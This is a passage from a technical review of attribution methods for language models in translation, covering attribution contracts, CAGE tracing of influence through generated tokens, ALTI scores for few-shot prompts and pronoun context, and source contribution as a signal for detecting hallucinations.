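The algorithm starts from the hidden vector, so it finds the same routes for every candidate word. A researcher can still contrast two prompts, as in activation patching, the usual method for finding such routes. In patching, researchers copy internal values from one run of the model into another and check whether the prediction changes. This takes many runs, and an automated version needed 8 minutes for a batch of 50 examples, compared with 5 seconds for the algorithm.

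The choice of contrast matters here as much as it does for words. One test uses prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 should continue with a number above 32. If the comparison prompt has 01 in place of 32, the model uses largely the same heads, because it still has to find a larger number. If it has 00 instead, the heads that compare numbers become less important, so the contrast reveals them. Any contrastive explanation depends on the comparison in this way, including one based on Ferrando and Voita's own routes, although they take this dependence as evidence that patching is fragile.

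They also collected edge scores from Llama 2 on 1,000 sentences and found that the pattern of active components depended more on the token the model had just read than on the one it was about to predict. If this holds for translation, much of a route graph for the predicted word "barks" will show how the model processes the preceding word, "dog".

### Attribution contracts

Even a correct attribution for a word doesn't explain a whole translation, because each word the model writes becomes an input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for such models have no fixed meaning until one has specified five things:

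- the score, such as a logit or a log-probability;
- the conditioning, meaning what stays fixed during the calculation;
- the output, which may be one token or a longer span;
- the process by which the model generates, such as left to right;
- the eligible features, meaning the tokens that can receive attribution.

The initials spell SCOPE. Nguyen calls a full specification an attribution contract and illustrates it with a prompt to translate "The dog is black." into French. The model outputs "Le chien est noir."

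| Contract | Score | Held fixed | Eligible features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | log-probability of "noir" | nothing | prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Prompt-conditioned | log-probability of "noir" | "Le chien est" | prompt |
| Span-level | log-probability of the whole translation | the whole translation | prompt |

A method that holds the prefix fixed doesn't vary or score "Le chien est", though the model still reads those tokens. Under the local contract, most of the attribution for "noir" falls on "Le chien est", because that prefix makes an adjective likely. Under the prompt-conditioned contract, most of it falls on "black". Both results are correct, but they answer different questions, because only the local contract scores the prefix.

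Nguyen calls it the self-attribution fallacy to conclude that the prompt didn't matter because most of the attribution falls on the model's own words. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and the preceding words of the summary have the highest scores. A misleading passage in the source document may still have started the error, and only an attribution restricted to the document could identify it. Someone who decided from the scores that the document played no part might change how the model generates text and miss that passage.

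The prompt-conditioned contract has a corresponding risk, because its scores measure what the prompt adds once the prefix is known, which may be very little. When the model predicts "by" after "I should like to begin", some German word in the prompt will rank first even if the prefix alone was enough to predict "by".

### How much attribution falls on the model's own words

Nguyen measured this with OLMoE, a decoder-only model that sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward "experts". The model answered 120 factual questions in up to 16 tokens each, and Nguyen used Integrated Gradients to attribute the logit of every generated token. The table gives the average shares of the absolute scores.

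| Part of the input | Share |
|---|---|
| Tokens that mark the chat format | 36% |
| The model's own answer so far | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt | 10% |

Much of the 36% fell on the first token, an attention sink. If we exclude the format tokens, the model's own words have 45% and the question 39%. So even in short answers, a model's own output can have a larger share than the question.

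The pattern matters more than the precise figures. The scores should add up to the total change in the logit, but in OLMoE they missed it by a median of 47% even with 200 steps. The model can switch experts abruptly along the path, and gradients don't capture these jumps. Taking absolute values also counts tokens that lowered the logit. The share for the model's own words presumably depends on the answer's length, since the first token has no earlier answer tokens to draw on.

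When Nguyen held the answer prefix fixed, the ranking of the prompt tokens also changed. Its rank correlation with the original ranking was only 0.63, and the top five tokens overlapped by 56%. With Integrated Gradients, deleting the prefix scores afterwards therefore doesn't turn a local attribution into a prompt-conditioned one.

The choice of score mattered about as much. Rankings for a token's logit and its log-probability had a correlation of 0.57, although both concern the same token. The gradients show why:

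$$\nabla \log P(w) = \nabla \ell_w - \sum_v P(v)\,\nabla \ell_v = \sum_v P(v)\,\nabla(\ell_w - \ell_v) .$$

Attributing the log-probability is thus already contrastive, because it compares the word with every other word, weighting each by its probability. Attributing the raw logit includes support that a token gives to all words equally.

### Tracing influence through generated tokens

Attribution can also trace the model's own words back to the prompt instead of holding them fixed. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, do this with CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). They criticise the usual approach, which attributes each generated token separately, discards the scores on earlier generated tokens and adds up the rest. This loses any influence the prompt had on a later token through an earlier generated one.

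CAGE can use any attribution method that scores all preceding tokens. For every generated token, it sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. If $A_{t,i}$ is the resulting share of token $i$ in token $t$, the traced share of prompt token $p$ is

$$Y_{t,p} = A_{t,p} + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{generated},\; i<t} A_{t,i}\,Y_{i,p} .$$

Suppose a model has written two tokens. Token 1 draws 0.8 on the source sentence and 0.2 on the instruction. Token 2 draws 0.2 on the source, 0.1 on the instruction and 0.7 on token 1. Traced back, the source has

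$$0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.76$$

of token 2, and the instruction has $0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.24$. Simply dropping the 0.7 and rescaling would give the source 0.67. A local attribution gives it 0.20, which could easily look like a sign that the model was ignoring the source.

For all tokens together, CAGE computes $\mathbf{Y} = \mathbf{A}(\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{A})^{-1}$, which equals $\mathbf{A} + \mathbf{A}^2 + \mathbf{A}^3 + \dots$ and so adds up paths of every length. To explain a longer output, CAGE sums the rows for that output's tokens. CAGE resembles attention rollout, but it multiplies through the tokens the model has already written instead of the layers that predict one token.

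Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with tasks in which later steps build on earlier ones. They added irrelevant sentences to math word problems and checked whether each necessary sentence got a roughly equal share of the attribution. CAGE did better than the usual approach in 17 of 20 of these comparisons, and also in their deletion tests. The result on equal shares may partly reflect the measure, because combining many paths tends to even out the scores. They scored whole sentences and didn't test translation, where the steps are single words and the source stays directly relevant throughout.

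CAGE's main weakness is that it treats each token as a fixed mixture of its origins, whatever a later token used it for. Suppose "chien" came mostly from "dog" and only slightly from the instruction to write French. If the model then used "chien" only as a sign that it was writing French, the credit should go to the instruction, but CAGE gives most of it to "dog". CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, which removes any influence that worked by ruling words out. Walker and Ewetz present CAGE as a simplified model of influence, not a description of the network's computation, which seems right.

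### The same error in encoder-decoder models

The self-attribution fallacy also applies to encoder-decoder models, because they read their own previous words too. The source contribution in both ALTI+ and the LRP of Voita and colleagues is local, because the target prefix can receive part of the credit. If "dog" contributes 0.20 to "barks", the source may still be responsible for that 0.20, since "dog" came from "Hund". The decline in source contribution that Voita and colleagues found over the course of a sentence therefore shows that later words depend less directly on the source, but not that the source had less influence on them overall.

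Tracing the prefix back would not give a better figure here. The LRP scores leave out the start token, so the first word has a source contribution of 100%. The second word can draw only on the source and the first word, so its traced contribution is also 100%, as is that of every later word. A hallucination would therefore get the same result as a perfect translation. ALTI+ includes the start token, so its traced figure can be lower. In the earlier two-word example, "barks" received 0.64 directly from the source and 0.16 from "dog", which itself had a source contribution of 0.64. The traced contribution of "barks" is therefore 0.74, and the remaining 0.26 is attributed to the start token, which has no content.

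Tracing also makes no sense when the prefix didn't come from the model, as in Voita and colleagues' experiments with unrelated sentences, because those words weren't generated from the source. For encoder-decoder models, the local split is therefore more informative, provided it is read as describing only the next word.

Tracing has more origins to distinguish in a decoder-only model, because the prompt contains instructions and examples as well as the source. If the model copies one of the examples, the first copied words should draw on that example, and CAGE carries this attribution forward to the words that follow. The traced source contribution would then be low throughout the copied passage, even for words that the model predicted mostly from its own prefix.

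## How translating LLMs use examples, source and earlier output

Zaranis and colleagues made the most direct transfer of ALTI to decoder-only translation, measuring how much each part of a prompt contributes to the output. They found that examples near the start of the prompt score higher than later ones. Rollout under a causal mask pushes scores towards early tokens, so this pattern could come from the models or from the method.

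### Scoring the parts of a prompt

Each prompt contains five sample translations, followed by the sentence to translate. A label naming the language comes before every sentence. Zaranis and colleagues divide the text into twelve parts: the source side and target side of each example, the source sentence, and the target prefix. ALTI gives $M_{t,j}$, the share of input token $j$ in the last hidden vector for output token $t$. The score of a part $p$ is the sum over its tokens, averaged over the $T$ tokens of the translation:

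$$c(p) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j\in p} M_{t,j} .$$

If the scores of the tokens in "Der Hund bellt." add up to 0.30 for "The", 0.20 for "dog" and 0.25 for "barks", the source sentence's average score over these three words is 0.25.

Zaranis and colleagues don't mention any correction for the length of a part. Without one, a part with 30 tokens would score three times as high as a part with 10 if every token had the same score.

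They compared four versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The table gives each model's BLEU score on the test data from 2022.

| Model | Training added to Llama 2 | German–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | none | 28.4 | 21.1 |
| Tower-Mono | 20 billion tokens of monolingual text | 28.2 | 23.4 |
| Tower | 20 billion tokens, one third of them from sentences paired with translations | 30.2 | 29.4 |
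| TowerInstruct | as Tower, then instructions for translation tasks | 35.2 | 42.7 |

The tests covered translation between English and German and between English and Russian, in both directions, with 1,017 to 1,174 sentences per direction. The examples came from a published set chosen for quality and similarity to the test sentence. Zaranis and colleagues shuffled them so that the most similar example had no fixed position.

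### Earlier examples score higher

On average, the scores of the five examples fall from the first to the last like a staircase. To see how often this happens in individual prompts, Zaranis and colleagues checked whether the first $K$ of the $N = 5$ examples were in descending order and all above the rest. For example, the scores 0.33, 0.24, 0.16, 0.17 and 0.10 pass for $K = 1$ and $K = 2$ but fail for $K = 3$, because the fourth example scores higher than the third. With a random order, the probability of passing is

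$$\frac{(N-K)!}{N!} ,$$

which is 20% for $K = 1$, 5% for $K = 2$, 1.7% for $K = 3$ and 0.8% for $K = 4$.

In German–English translation, the first example had the highest score in over 95% of prompts for Llama 2 and Tower-Mono. The rate was slightly lower for the two models trained on parallel data (sentences paired with their translations). All four models exceeded chance at every $K$.

The pass rate also fell as $K$ rose, which Zaranis and colleagues take as a sign that the bias weakens further down the prompt. But the rate can't rise with $K$, because any prompt that passes for $K = 2$ also passes for $K = 1$. A fairer check would measure how often the second example ranks highest among the last four, which would be 25% of the time by chance.

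The examples contributed much less in Tower and TowerInstruct than in Llama 2. Zaranis and colleagues suggest that a model trained on parallel data can already do the task and needs the examples less. Tower-Mono had as much extra training as Tower, but without parallel data, and it behaved more like Llama 2. The parallel data therefore seem to matter more than the extra training itself.

### Whether rollout creates the staircase

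Even a model that ignored content could produce a staircase. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives a formula for attention spread evenly over all permitted positions, without residual connections. After $H$ layers, the density of influence at relative position $x$, where 0 is the start of the sequence and 1 the end, is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{x}\Big)^{H-1} .$$

With two layers and five examples of equal length filling the sequence, the examples would get 52%, 24%, 14%, 7% and 2%. Real models have residual connections, which slow this drift, but they also have many more layers.

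Zaranis and colleagues tested the role of position by adding a one-line task description before the examples. It scored far below the other parts, although it came first. Length could explain some of this gap, because the description has only about ten tokens. The twelve original parts averaged at most 33 tokens, given the limit of 400 for prompt and output together.

The formula can show whether length alone could explain the low score. Suppose the description has 10 tokens, and the source sentence and each side of each example have 30 each. The table gives the shares for two layers of even attention just before the model writes the first word.

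| Part of the prompt | Share from position and length alone | Score measured with ALTI |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | 13% | lower than the other parts |
| First example, source side | 24% | high |
| Fifth example, target side | 1% | low, but above the description |
| Source sentence | 0.4% | the highest part in Tower |

The description scores below the first example, but this is weak evidence that content matters, because a short part can score below a longer one even when position favours it. Better evidence is that the description also scores below the last example, and that the source sentence scores high even though it comes after all the examples.

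In another test, Zaranis and colleagues replaced the last example with a copy of the test sentence and its correct translation, which the model could repeat. This greatly weakened the bias towards the first example in Tower and TowerInstruct. In Llama 2 and Tower-Mono, the first example still ranked highest far more often than chance, although the bias almost disappeared for $K$ above 1. Zaranis and colleagues suggest that the model also uses the first example to work out which languages and output format to use.

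The near-disappearance above $K = 1$ may be a smaller change than it looks. If the five examples scored 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.25, with the copy last, the copy would rank second and the other four would keep their order. The prompt would still fail for every $K$ above 1.

These tests show that position isn't the only influence on the scores. But shuffling evens out the content of the five examples, so the average staircase among them must come from their position. Tower's staircase is weaker than Llama 2's, although both models have the same mask and number of layers, so those two features don't fully determine its size.

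It is harder to tell whether the early examples actually influence the translation more. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) objects that rollout shows how information moves inside the model but doesn't measure a token's influence on the prediction. One could measure that influence by deleting either the first or the fifth example and comparing how much each deletion lowers the probability of the same translation. Zaranis and colleagues don't report such a test.

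Experiments that change the prompt give only indirect evidence:

- Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved the whole block of examples to different places in the prompts of ten LLMs. Accuracy was highest and most stable with the examples at the start, by up to 6 points. This fits a strong influence of early text, but the tasks were classification, question answering, summarisation and reasoning, and the experiment didn't compare the first example with the last.
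- *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) filled long prompts for Javanese translation with either the first examples in a collection or a random selection. Translation quality was similar. The paper leaves the effect of order to future work, but suggests that the examples closest to the test sentence may have the strongest influence. ALTI ranks them the other way round.

Nobody appears to have repeated the ALTI experiment on a newer model family, and Zaranis and colleagues caution that they studied only models based on Llama 2. The staircase might look different in other families, as some newer models limit many of their layers to a window of recent tokens. Wu and colleagues found that a smaller window reduces the bias towards the start of the sequence.

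### Source sides and target sides of examples

In every model and translation direction, the source side of an example scored higher than its target side. The source side comes first in each example, so position alone could produce this result. The higher scores therefore don't establish that the model learns more from the source sentences than from their translations.

The rankings for Tower partly fit this explanation. In English–German, the scores follow the order of the prompt, starting with the first example's source side, then its target side, then the second example's source side. In German–English, every example's source side scores higher than any example's target side. Length may explain the difference, because German usually takes more tokens than English in Llama 2's vocabulary. The extra length would raise the scores of the German sides in both directions, widening the gap between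 source and target sides in German–English and narrowing it in English–German.

Length is unlikely to explain the whole result, though. Llama 2 splits Russian into even more tokens, yet the shorter English side still scored higher when the model translated into Russian. That leaves position and the role of the source side as possible causes. Writing the translation before the source in each example could separate them, but Zaranis and colleagues kept the usual order.

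The test sentence's source also contributed more when the LLMs translated into English than out of it. Encoder-decoder models show the same difference. In the LLMs, however, the non-English source sentence would score higher simply because it has more tokens. Dividing each part's score by its number of tokens would show how much of the difference remains.

### Changes during generation

Zaranis and colleagues divided each translation into ten stages of equal length to track how the scores changed. In Tower, the source sentence scored highest at every stage, and the ranking of the examples by score stayed the same. The target prefix's score rose as the prefix grew, and the source's score fell near the end. Voita and colleagues had used layer-wise relevance propagation to find the same two trends in encoder-decoder models.

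The agreement is encouraging because the architectures and methods both differ. However, a longer prefix contributes more partly because it has more tokens. This may also explain why the prefix's contribution grew faster in English–German than in German–English, since German output probably has more tokens at each stage. Zaranis and colleagues instead suggest that a model relies more on the examples and source when translating from a language other than English.

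An average over the whole output can hide useful changes. In some prompts with an example very similar to the test sentence, the source contribution for Llama 2 and Tower started low and later rose to normal, and both translations were correct. When Tower wrongly copied an example, its source contribution fell instead.

### Context from earlier sentences

A prompt can also contain earlier sentences from the same document, and these give attribution a clearer target than examples do. In "One of the Chinese worked in an amusement park. It was closed for the season.", the pronoun "it" refers to the amusement park, its antecedent. German has three words for "it", and the right one here is "er" because "Vergnügungspark" (amusement park) is masculine. A model that chooses "er" for the right reason should draw on the antecedent in either the English text or its German translation.

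*On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* (Mohammed and Niculae, 2024) used ALTI+ to check this in small encoder-decoder models trained on TED talks. One model translated single sentences. A concatenation model took up to five earlier sentences in the same sequence as the current one, and continued from their translations. A multi-encoder model used separate encoders for the current sentence, the earlier source sentences and their translations.

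ALTI+ needs only a small change for the last design. The encoders can't exchange information, so the matrix for the encoder side has one block per encoder and zeros elsewhere:

$$\mathbf{E} = \begin{pmatrix} \mathbf{E}_{\text{source context}} & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \mathbf{E}_{\text{source}} & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & \mathbf{E}_{\text{target context}} \end{pmatrix} .$$

The rest of the calculation stays the same. The table gives the English–German results for pronouns whose antecedent is one to five sentences back. To measure accuracy, the researchers checked whether the model gave the correct translation a higher probability than versions with a wrong pronoun.

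| Model | Antecedent's share | Share of all context | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence model, given context anyway | 1.7% | 89.7% | 42% | 47% |
| Concatenation | 2.9% | 78.1% | 45% | 58% |
| Multi-encoder | 0.07% | 2.4% | 43% | 43% |

For the multi-encoder model, the attribution results match its behaviour. The context contributed almost nothing, and replacing it with random words left the BLEU score at 23.7. The concatenation model's BLEU score was 23.3 with the correct context, 20.2 with random words and 23.4 with no context, so the correct context helped with pronouns but didn't raise BLEU. Mohammed and Niculae tested only one simple multi-encoder design, and don't claim that others would also make so little use of context.

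Five of the six sentences in the concatenation model's input are context, so the context would get about 83% if every word had the same score. The model's 78.1% is slightly below that. The antecedent's 2.9% is also close to what equal scores would give. The test sentences average about 8.5 words, so six sentences and their translations have roughly 100 words, and an antecedent with one word on each side would get 2%.

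A high share also doesn't guarantee a good translation. The single-sentence model gave nearly 90% to the context, but its BLEU score fell to 3.5 because it had never learned to handle such long inputs. In French, it gave the antecedent a larger share than the concatenation model (3.6% against 2.6%) but chose the right pronoun less often (81% against 85%). Mohammed and Niculae therefore recommend reporting attribution and accuracy separately.

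Software had identified the antecedents in these tests. Mohammed and Niculae repeated the French measurement with 5,961 cases in which people had marked the helpful words, and concluded that automatic marking gives similar results. The models ranked in the same order, but the concatenation model's share fell from 2.6% to 1.0%, while the multi-encoder model's rose from 0.25% to 0.53%. Automatic marking seems good enough to rank these models, but not to measure the difference between them.

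### Pronouns in LLM translation

Researchers later studied the same question in five LLMs. They scored the antecedent with both ALTI-Logit and erasure, a perturbation method, because explanation methods often disagree. Neither method showed a clear pattern.

This doesn't show that LLMs ignore the antecedent. EuroLLM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters, chose the right German pronoun in 83% of cases with only one earlier sentence as context. To do so, it almost certainly had to get the noun's gender from somewhere.

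The scores may be unclear because of what the researchers chose to explain. If they score "er" alone, words that support any pronoun can hide the antecedent's small but decisive contribution. A contrastive score for "er" rather than "sie" would remove most of that general support.

Another approach is to change the model's attention directly. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, did this with two EuroLLM models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, translating from English into German, French, Polish and Russian. They make a single attention head give a chosen total weight $C$ to the antecedent when the model predicts the pronoun. If $a_k$ is the head's attention score for token $k$ before the softmax, each of the antecedent's $n$ tokens gets the new score

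$$\tilde a = \log\left(\frac{C}{n(1-C)} \sum_{k\,\notin\,\text{antecedent}} e^{a_k}\right) .$$

The other tokens keep their scores and share the remaining weight in the same proportions as before. Setting $C$ to 0.99 tests whether more attention to the antecedent helps, and setting it to 0.01 tests whether the model depends on that attention.

In EuroLLM 1.7B, raising the attention weight in single heads improved pronoun accuracy by up to 3.6 points. For two of these heads, the gain came from attending to the antecedent's translation in the earlier German text. *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (2024) also found that attention to the earlier target text affected pronoun accuracy most. That study used human translations as the earlier text. In normal use, the earlier text is the LLM's own translation, so a gender mistake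 there could carry over to the pronoun.

Maka and colleagues then trained individual heads to attend more to the relevant words. Accuracy improved by 1.0 to 2.7 points, and BLEU fell by at most about half a point. The training data came from a different collection than the pronoun test, so the heads are less likely to have merely fitted the test examples.

Heads that already gave a lot of attention to relevant words often had little effect. In EuroLLM 1.7B, raising the weight of two such heads to 0.99 or lowering it to 0.01 caused no statistically significant change in accuracy. Maka and colleagues suspect that other heads do the same job and compensate. If so, a token can have a high ALTI score because several heads attend to it, even though the model doesn't depend on any one of them.

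Testing every head with every pair of words would have taken thousands of runs per model, so Maka and colleagues used gradients to choose which combinations to test. They computed how the difference in probability between the right and wrong pronouns responds to each attention weight, then averaged the result over many sentences. Testing only the top 3% for most tasks cut the computation by more than 96%. The averages were good predictors of which heads would help, but the gradients for individual sentences sometimes changed sign as the attention weight increased. A gradient at the model's actual attention weight can therefore give the wrong direction of effect for a single pronoun.

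## Low source contribution as a sign of hallucination

When Tower copied an example instead of translating, its source contribution fell. Researchers had already looked for such drops in encoder-decoder models, reasoning as follows:

1. A hallucination is detached from the source.
2. Detachment lowers the source contribution.
3. A low source contribution is therefore a sign of hallucination.

The third statement doesn't follow from the first two alone, because correct translations can also have low scores, and they far outnumber hallucinations. Suppose one translation in 1,000 is a hallucination. If every hallucination and 5% of the other translations score below some threshold, the threshold flags about 51 of the 1,000, and only one of them is a hallucination.

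### What counts as detached

Definitions of hallucination differ in how much of the output must be detached from the source. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) asked professional translators to mark a word as hallucinated if they could think of no connection between it and any source word. A "full" hallucination covers all but one or two words of the translation, a "partial" one covers at least three words, and the smallest category covers only one or two.

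A marked word can be correct. In one Spanish translation, "Speaker of the House" became "presidente de la Cámara de Representantes". The translators marked "de Representantes" because the English doesn't mention representatives, although the addition is correct. The sentence had a source contribution of 0.64, the same as a sentence without any marked words.

The first statement fits LLMs less well. According to *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), Guerreiro and colleagues found in 2023 that LLM hallucinations are mostly output in the wrong language, extra text and failed attempts to translate. A translation into the wrong language can still follow the source closely, and an example copied from the prompt is detached from the source sentence but still depends on the prompt.

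### Hallucinations that researchers induced

Natural hallucinations are rare, so early tests induced them. Ferrando and colleagues inserted an unknown-word token into the target prefix of their German–English model. They counted the new translation as a hallucination if it had a BLEU score of at most 3 and the original had scored at least 20. The ALTI+ source contribution fell sharply in these cases. But they compared sentences with and without the inserted token, so the token itself may have caused part of the drop. A better comparison would have used sentences that the model translated correctly despite the token.

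Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, instead altered English source sentences by misspelling words, capitalising them or adding a random token at the start. They collected 2,200 cases in which the Chinese translation changed almost completely, and measured contributions with the version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that Voita and colleagues had used. The source contribution was slightly higher in the hallucinations, by about 0.1.

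These results suggest that source contribution depends on what caused the error. A strange token in the prefix can make the model rely less on the source, while a strange token in the source can receive high relevance even when the translation is wrong. The score measures how much the model uses the source tokens, so a high score does not guarantee that the translation conveys their meaning.

Xu and colleagues found a different warning sign. The contributions came from few source tokens and hardly changed from one output word to the next. For "Der Hund bellt.", a working model would shift from "Der" to "Hund" and then to "bellt", while a hallucinating model might keep drawing on "Der". The total source contribution could still be 0.60 at every step for both models. Xu and colleagues built a classifier on such patterns, and it also worked on natural hallucinations in English–Chinese and German–English,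 where it outperformed detectors based on large pretrained models.

*Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) reports the same concentrated, static pattern in attention weights. However, Xu and colleagues found this pattern in attention only for repetitive or incoherent hallucinations. For fluent hallucinations, attention was less static than in normal translations, while the LRP scores were more static. The pattern therefore seems to be a more reliable sign of hallucination in contributions than in attention.

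### How to score a detector

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of hallucinations caught against the share of other translations wrongly flagged, as the threshold moves. The area has a simpler meaning. Take every pair of one hallucination and one other translation, and count how often the hallucination has the lower source contribution:

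$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|H|\,|G|}\sum_{h\in H}\sum_{g\in G}\mathbf{1}\big[s(h) < s(g)\big] .$$

Here $H$ is the set of hallucinations, $G$ the set of other translations, and $s$ the source contribution. The bracketed term is 1 if the inequality holds, 0 if it doesn't, and 1/2 for a tie. Suppose two hallucinations have source contributions of 0.30 and 0.45, and three other translations have 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. The hallucination has the lower value in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

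AUROC needs no threshold, but it is unaffected by how rare hallucinations are. A second measure, precision at 90% recall, is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is set to catch 90% of all hallucinations.

### Natural hallucinations in German–English

In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) ran the first test on natural hallucinations. They used data from Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, who had translated 1.8 million German sentences with a standard Transformer. Ten existing detection methods flagged suspicious translations, and annotators checked 3,415 of them. They found 323 hallucinations and 1,044 lesser errors, and judged the rest correct. The hallucinations were fully detached from the source, strongly detached (a significant part had no support in the source) or oscillatory (they wrongly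 repeated words or phrases).

Dale and colleagues averaged the ALTI+ source contribution over all output tokens. The main rival that also needs only the translation model was sequence log-probability, the average log-probability the model gave its own words:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid \mathbf{y}_{<t}, \mathbf{x}) .$$

The external methods use other models. LASER and LaBSE turn the source and translation into vectors and compare them. XNLI estimates whether the two sentences imply each other, and COMET-QE predicts translation quality. The table gives AUROC and precision at 90% recall, both in per cent, and orders the methods by their precision on fully detached hallucinations.

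| Method | AUROC, all hallucinations | AUROC, fully detached | Precision, all hallucinations | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 98.5 | 25.9 | 70.3 |
| ALTI+ | 84.9 | 98.7 | 12.5 | 67.4 |
| XNLI | 90.9 | 98.7 | 24.1 | 60.4 |
| Sequence log-probability | 83.0 | 93.5 | 13.9 | 31.0 |
| LASER | 79.4 | 91.2 | 14.4 | 20.8 |
| COMET-QE | 70.2 | 66.1 | 14.2 | 6.0 |

For fully detached hallucinations, ALTI+ has twice the precision of log-probability and does about as well as the best external methods. For all hallucinations, its precision is 12.5%, compared with 9.5% from flagging every translation in the set. Dale and colleagues suggest that precision is low because ALTI+ averages over the whole output, so a few detached words barely change the score. The ALTI+ scores of strongly detached hallucinations form two groups, one similar to the scores of fully detached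 hallucinations and the other to those of less severe errors.

The precision figures would also be lower in ordinary use, because hallucinations are much rarer there. Almost one in ten translations in this set is a hallucination, but 323 out of 1.8 million is about one in 5,600. The correct translations in the set may have been unusually hard to tell apart from hallucinations, since earlier detectors had flagged them, but that is unlikely to make up for such a large difference.

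### Eighteen translation directions

HalOmi tested whether these results hold for other languages. It pairs English with five languages that have plenty of training data (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish) and three that have little (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba), and also includes Spanish–Yoruba, all in both directions. Each direction has 144 to 197 translations from the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB. Dale and colleagues adapted AUROC to several levels of severity, so that the score also depends on ranking full hallucinations below partial ones.

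They then repeated the test on translations from a model they had damaged by multiplying the output of every cross-attention block by 0.3. The table gives percentages averaged over all directions.

| Method | Hallucinations, natural | Hallucinations, damaged model | Omissions, natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 79 | 72 | 56 |
| ALTI+ | 74 | 83 | 48 |
| ALTI+ per source token | 58 | 69 | 77 |
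| Unusual attention | 53 | 61 | 70 |
| COMET-QE | 75 | 71 | 59 |
| LaBSE | 78 | 82 | 64 |
| XNLI | 67 | 63 | 65 |

ALTI+ detects natural hallucinations less well than log-probability does. It does better only on hallucinations from the damaged model, which is unsurprising because weakening cross-attention directly lowers the source contribution. It still did better on these when Dale and colleagues matched the two sets of hallucinations for type of error. The same problem affects every test that induces hallucinations by weakening the link to the source, because such a test assumes that hallucinations have low source contribution instead of checking whether they do.

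External detectors need enough training data for the languages involved. For hallucinations and omissions together, XNLI fell from 79% in the high-resource directions to 52% in the low-resource ones, while ALTI+ rose from 62% to 67%. BLASER 2.0-QE, which uses multilingual sentence vectors to predict similarity of meaning, fell only from 85% to 79% and was the best method overall. The case for source contribution is therefore strongest for languages that no good external model covers.

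The attention-based method flags translations whose attention weights differ from those of good translations. It had worked well for German–English but was close to chance here. In NLLB, about 75% of the weight in most heads goes to the end-of-sentence token, and ignoring that token didn't improve the results much.

Dale and colleagues calculated every score separately for each translation direction. Detecting hallucinations with one threshold for many languages would be harder, because ordinary translations from English into Zulu or Xhosa already have low source contributions in M2M.

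### Omissions and single words

An omission is the reverse error, in which part of the source is missing from the translation. The ordinary source contribution can't detect omissions (48%), because every word the model did write may rest firmly on the source. The variant in the table's third row measures how much the model used each source token on average. If $R_{t,j}$ is the score of source token $j$ for output token $t$, this description suggests

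$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_{t,j} = \frac{T}{J}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{J} R_{t,j} ,$$

which is the ordinary source contribution times the length of the translation relative to the source. The published examples fit this formula. For "Kemet.", which NLLB left unchanged, both scores are 0.69. When it dropped the second half of a sentence, they were 0.56 and 0.29. The variant's 77% may therefore come largely from the length of the translation, and the length ratio alone would be a useful comparison.

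ALTI+ token contributions detected both hallucinated and omitted words better than log-probability did. The two methods make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. Log-probability tends to flag the beginnings of words and sentences, where the model is least certain, while ALTI+ tends to flag word endings, which depend more on the prefix. Averaging source contributions over a sentence can hide a hallucinated word. NLLB translated "Bye," as "Hasta luego, amigo.", adding "amigo" ("friend"), which isn't in the source. The average source contribution was 0.58, the same as for a correct translation of ":::Jeez."

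### The ALTI+ tool and added toxicity

Facebook Research released its ALTI+ tool for detecting hallucinations and missing content in translations. It adapts the original ALTI+ code to NLLB models that use all their parameters for every token. For each translation, the tool returns a matrix with one row per output token and one column per source or prefix token. For example, a translation with 9 output tokens, 12 source tokens and 9 prefix tokens gives a 9 by 21 matrix. Another function reduces the matrix to 18 summary scores, including the average source contribution. The tool works only with encoder-decoder models.

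Translation systems sometimes produce offensive words that have no basis in the source, a small but serious kind of hallucination. Zaranis and colleagues note that the NLLB team, and later Costa-jussà and colleagues, used ALTI to identify such toxicity. The 40% threshold for source contribution also caught many harmless words, so a low score is only a reason to check a word more closely.

### Hallucinations in translating LLMs

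Zaranis and colleagues tested the same idea on LLMs prompted with five examples. They used Llama 3 70B to sort each translation into one of four levels of hallucination and kept only the full hallucinations. Only three combinations of model and translation direction had enough cases to analyse.

| Model and direction | Full hallucinations | Translations | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower, German–English | 11 | 1,021 | 97.3 |
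| Tower, English–Russian | 10 | 1,107 | 88.7 |
| Llama 2, English–Russian | 23 | 1,107 | 52.3 |

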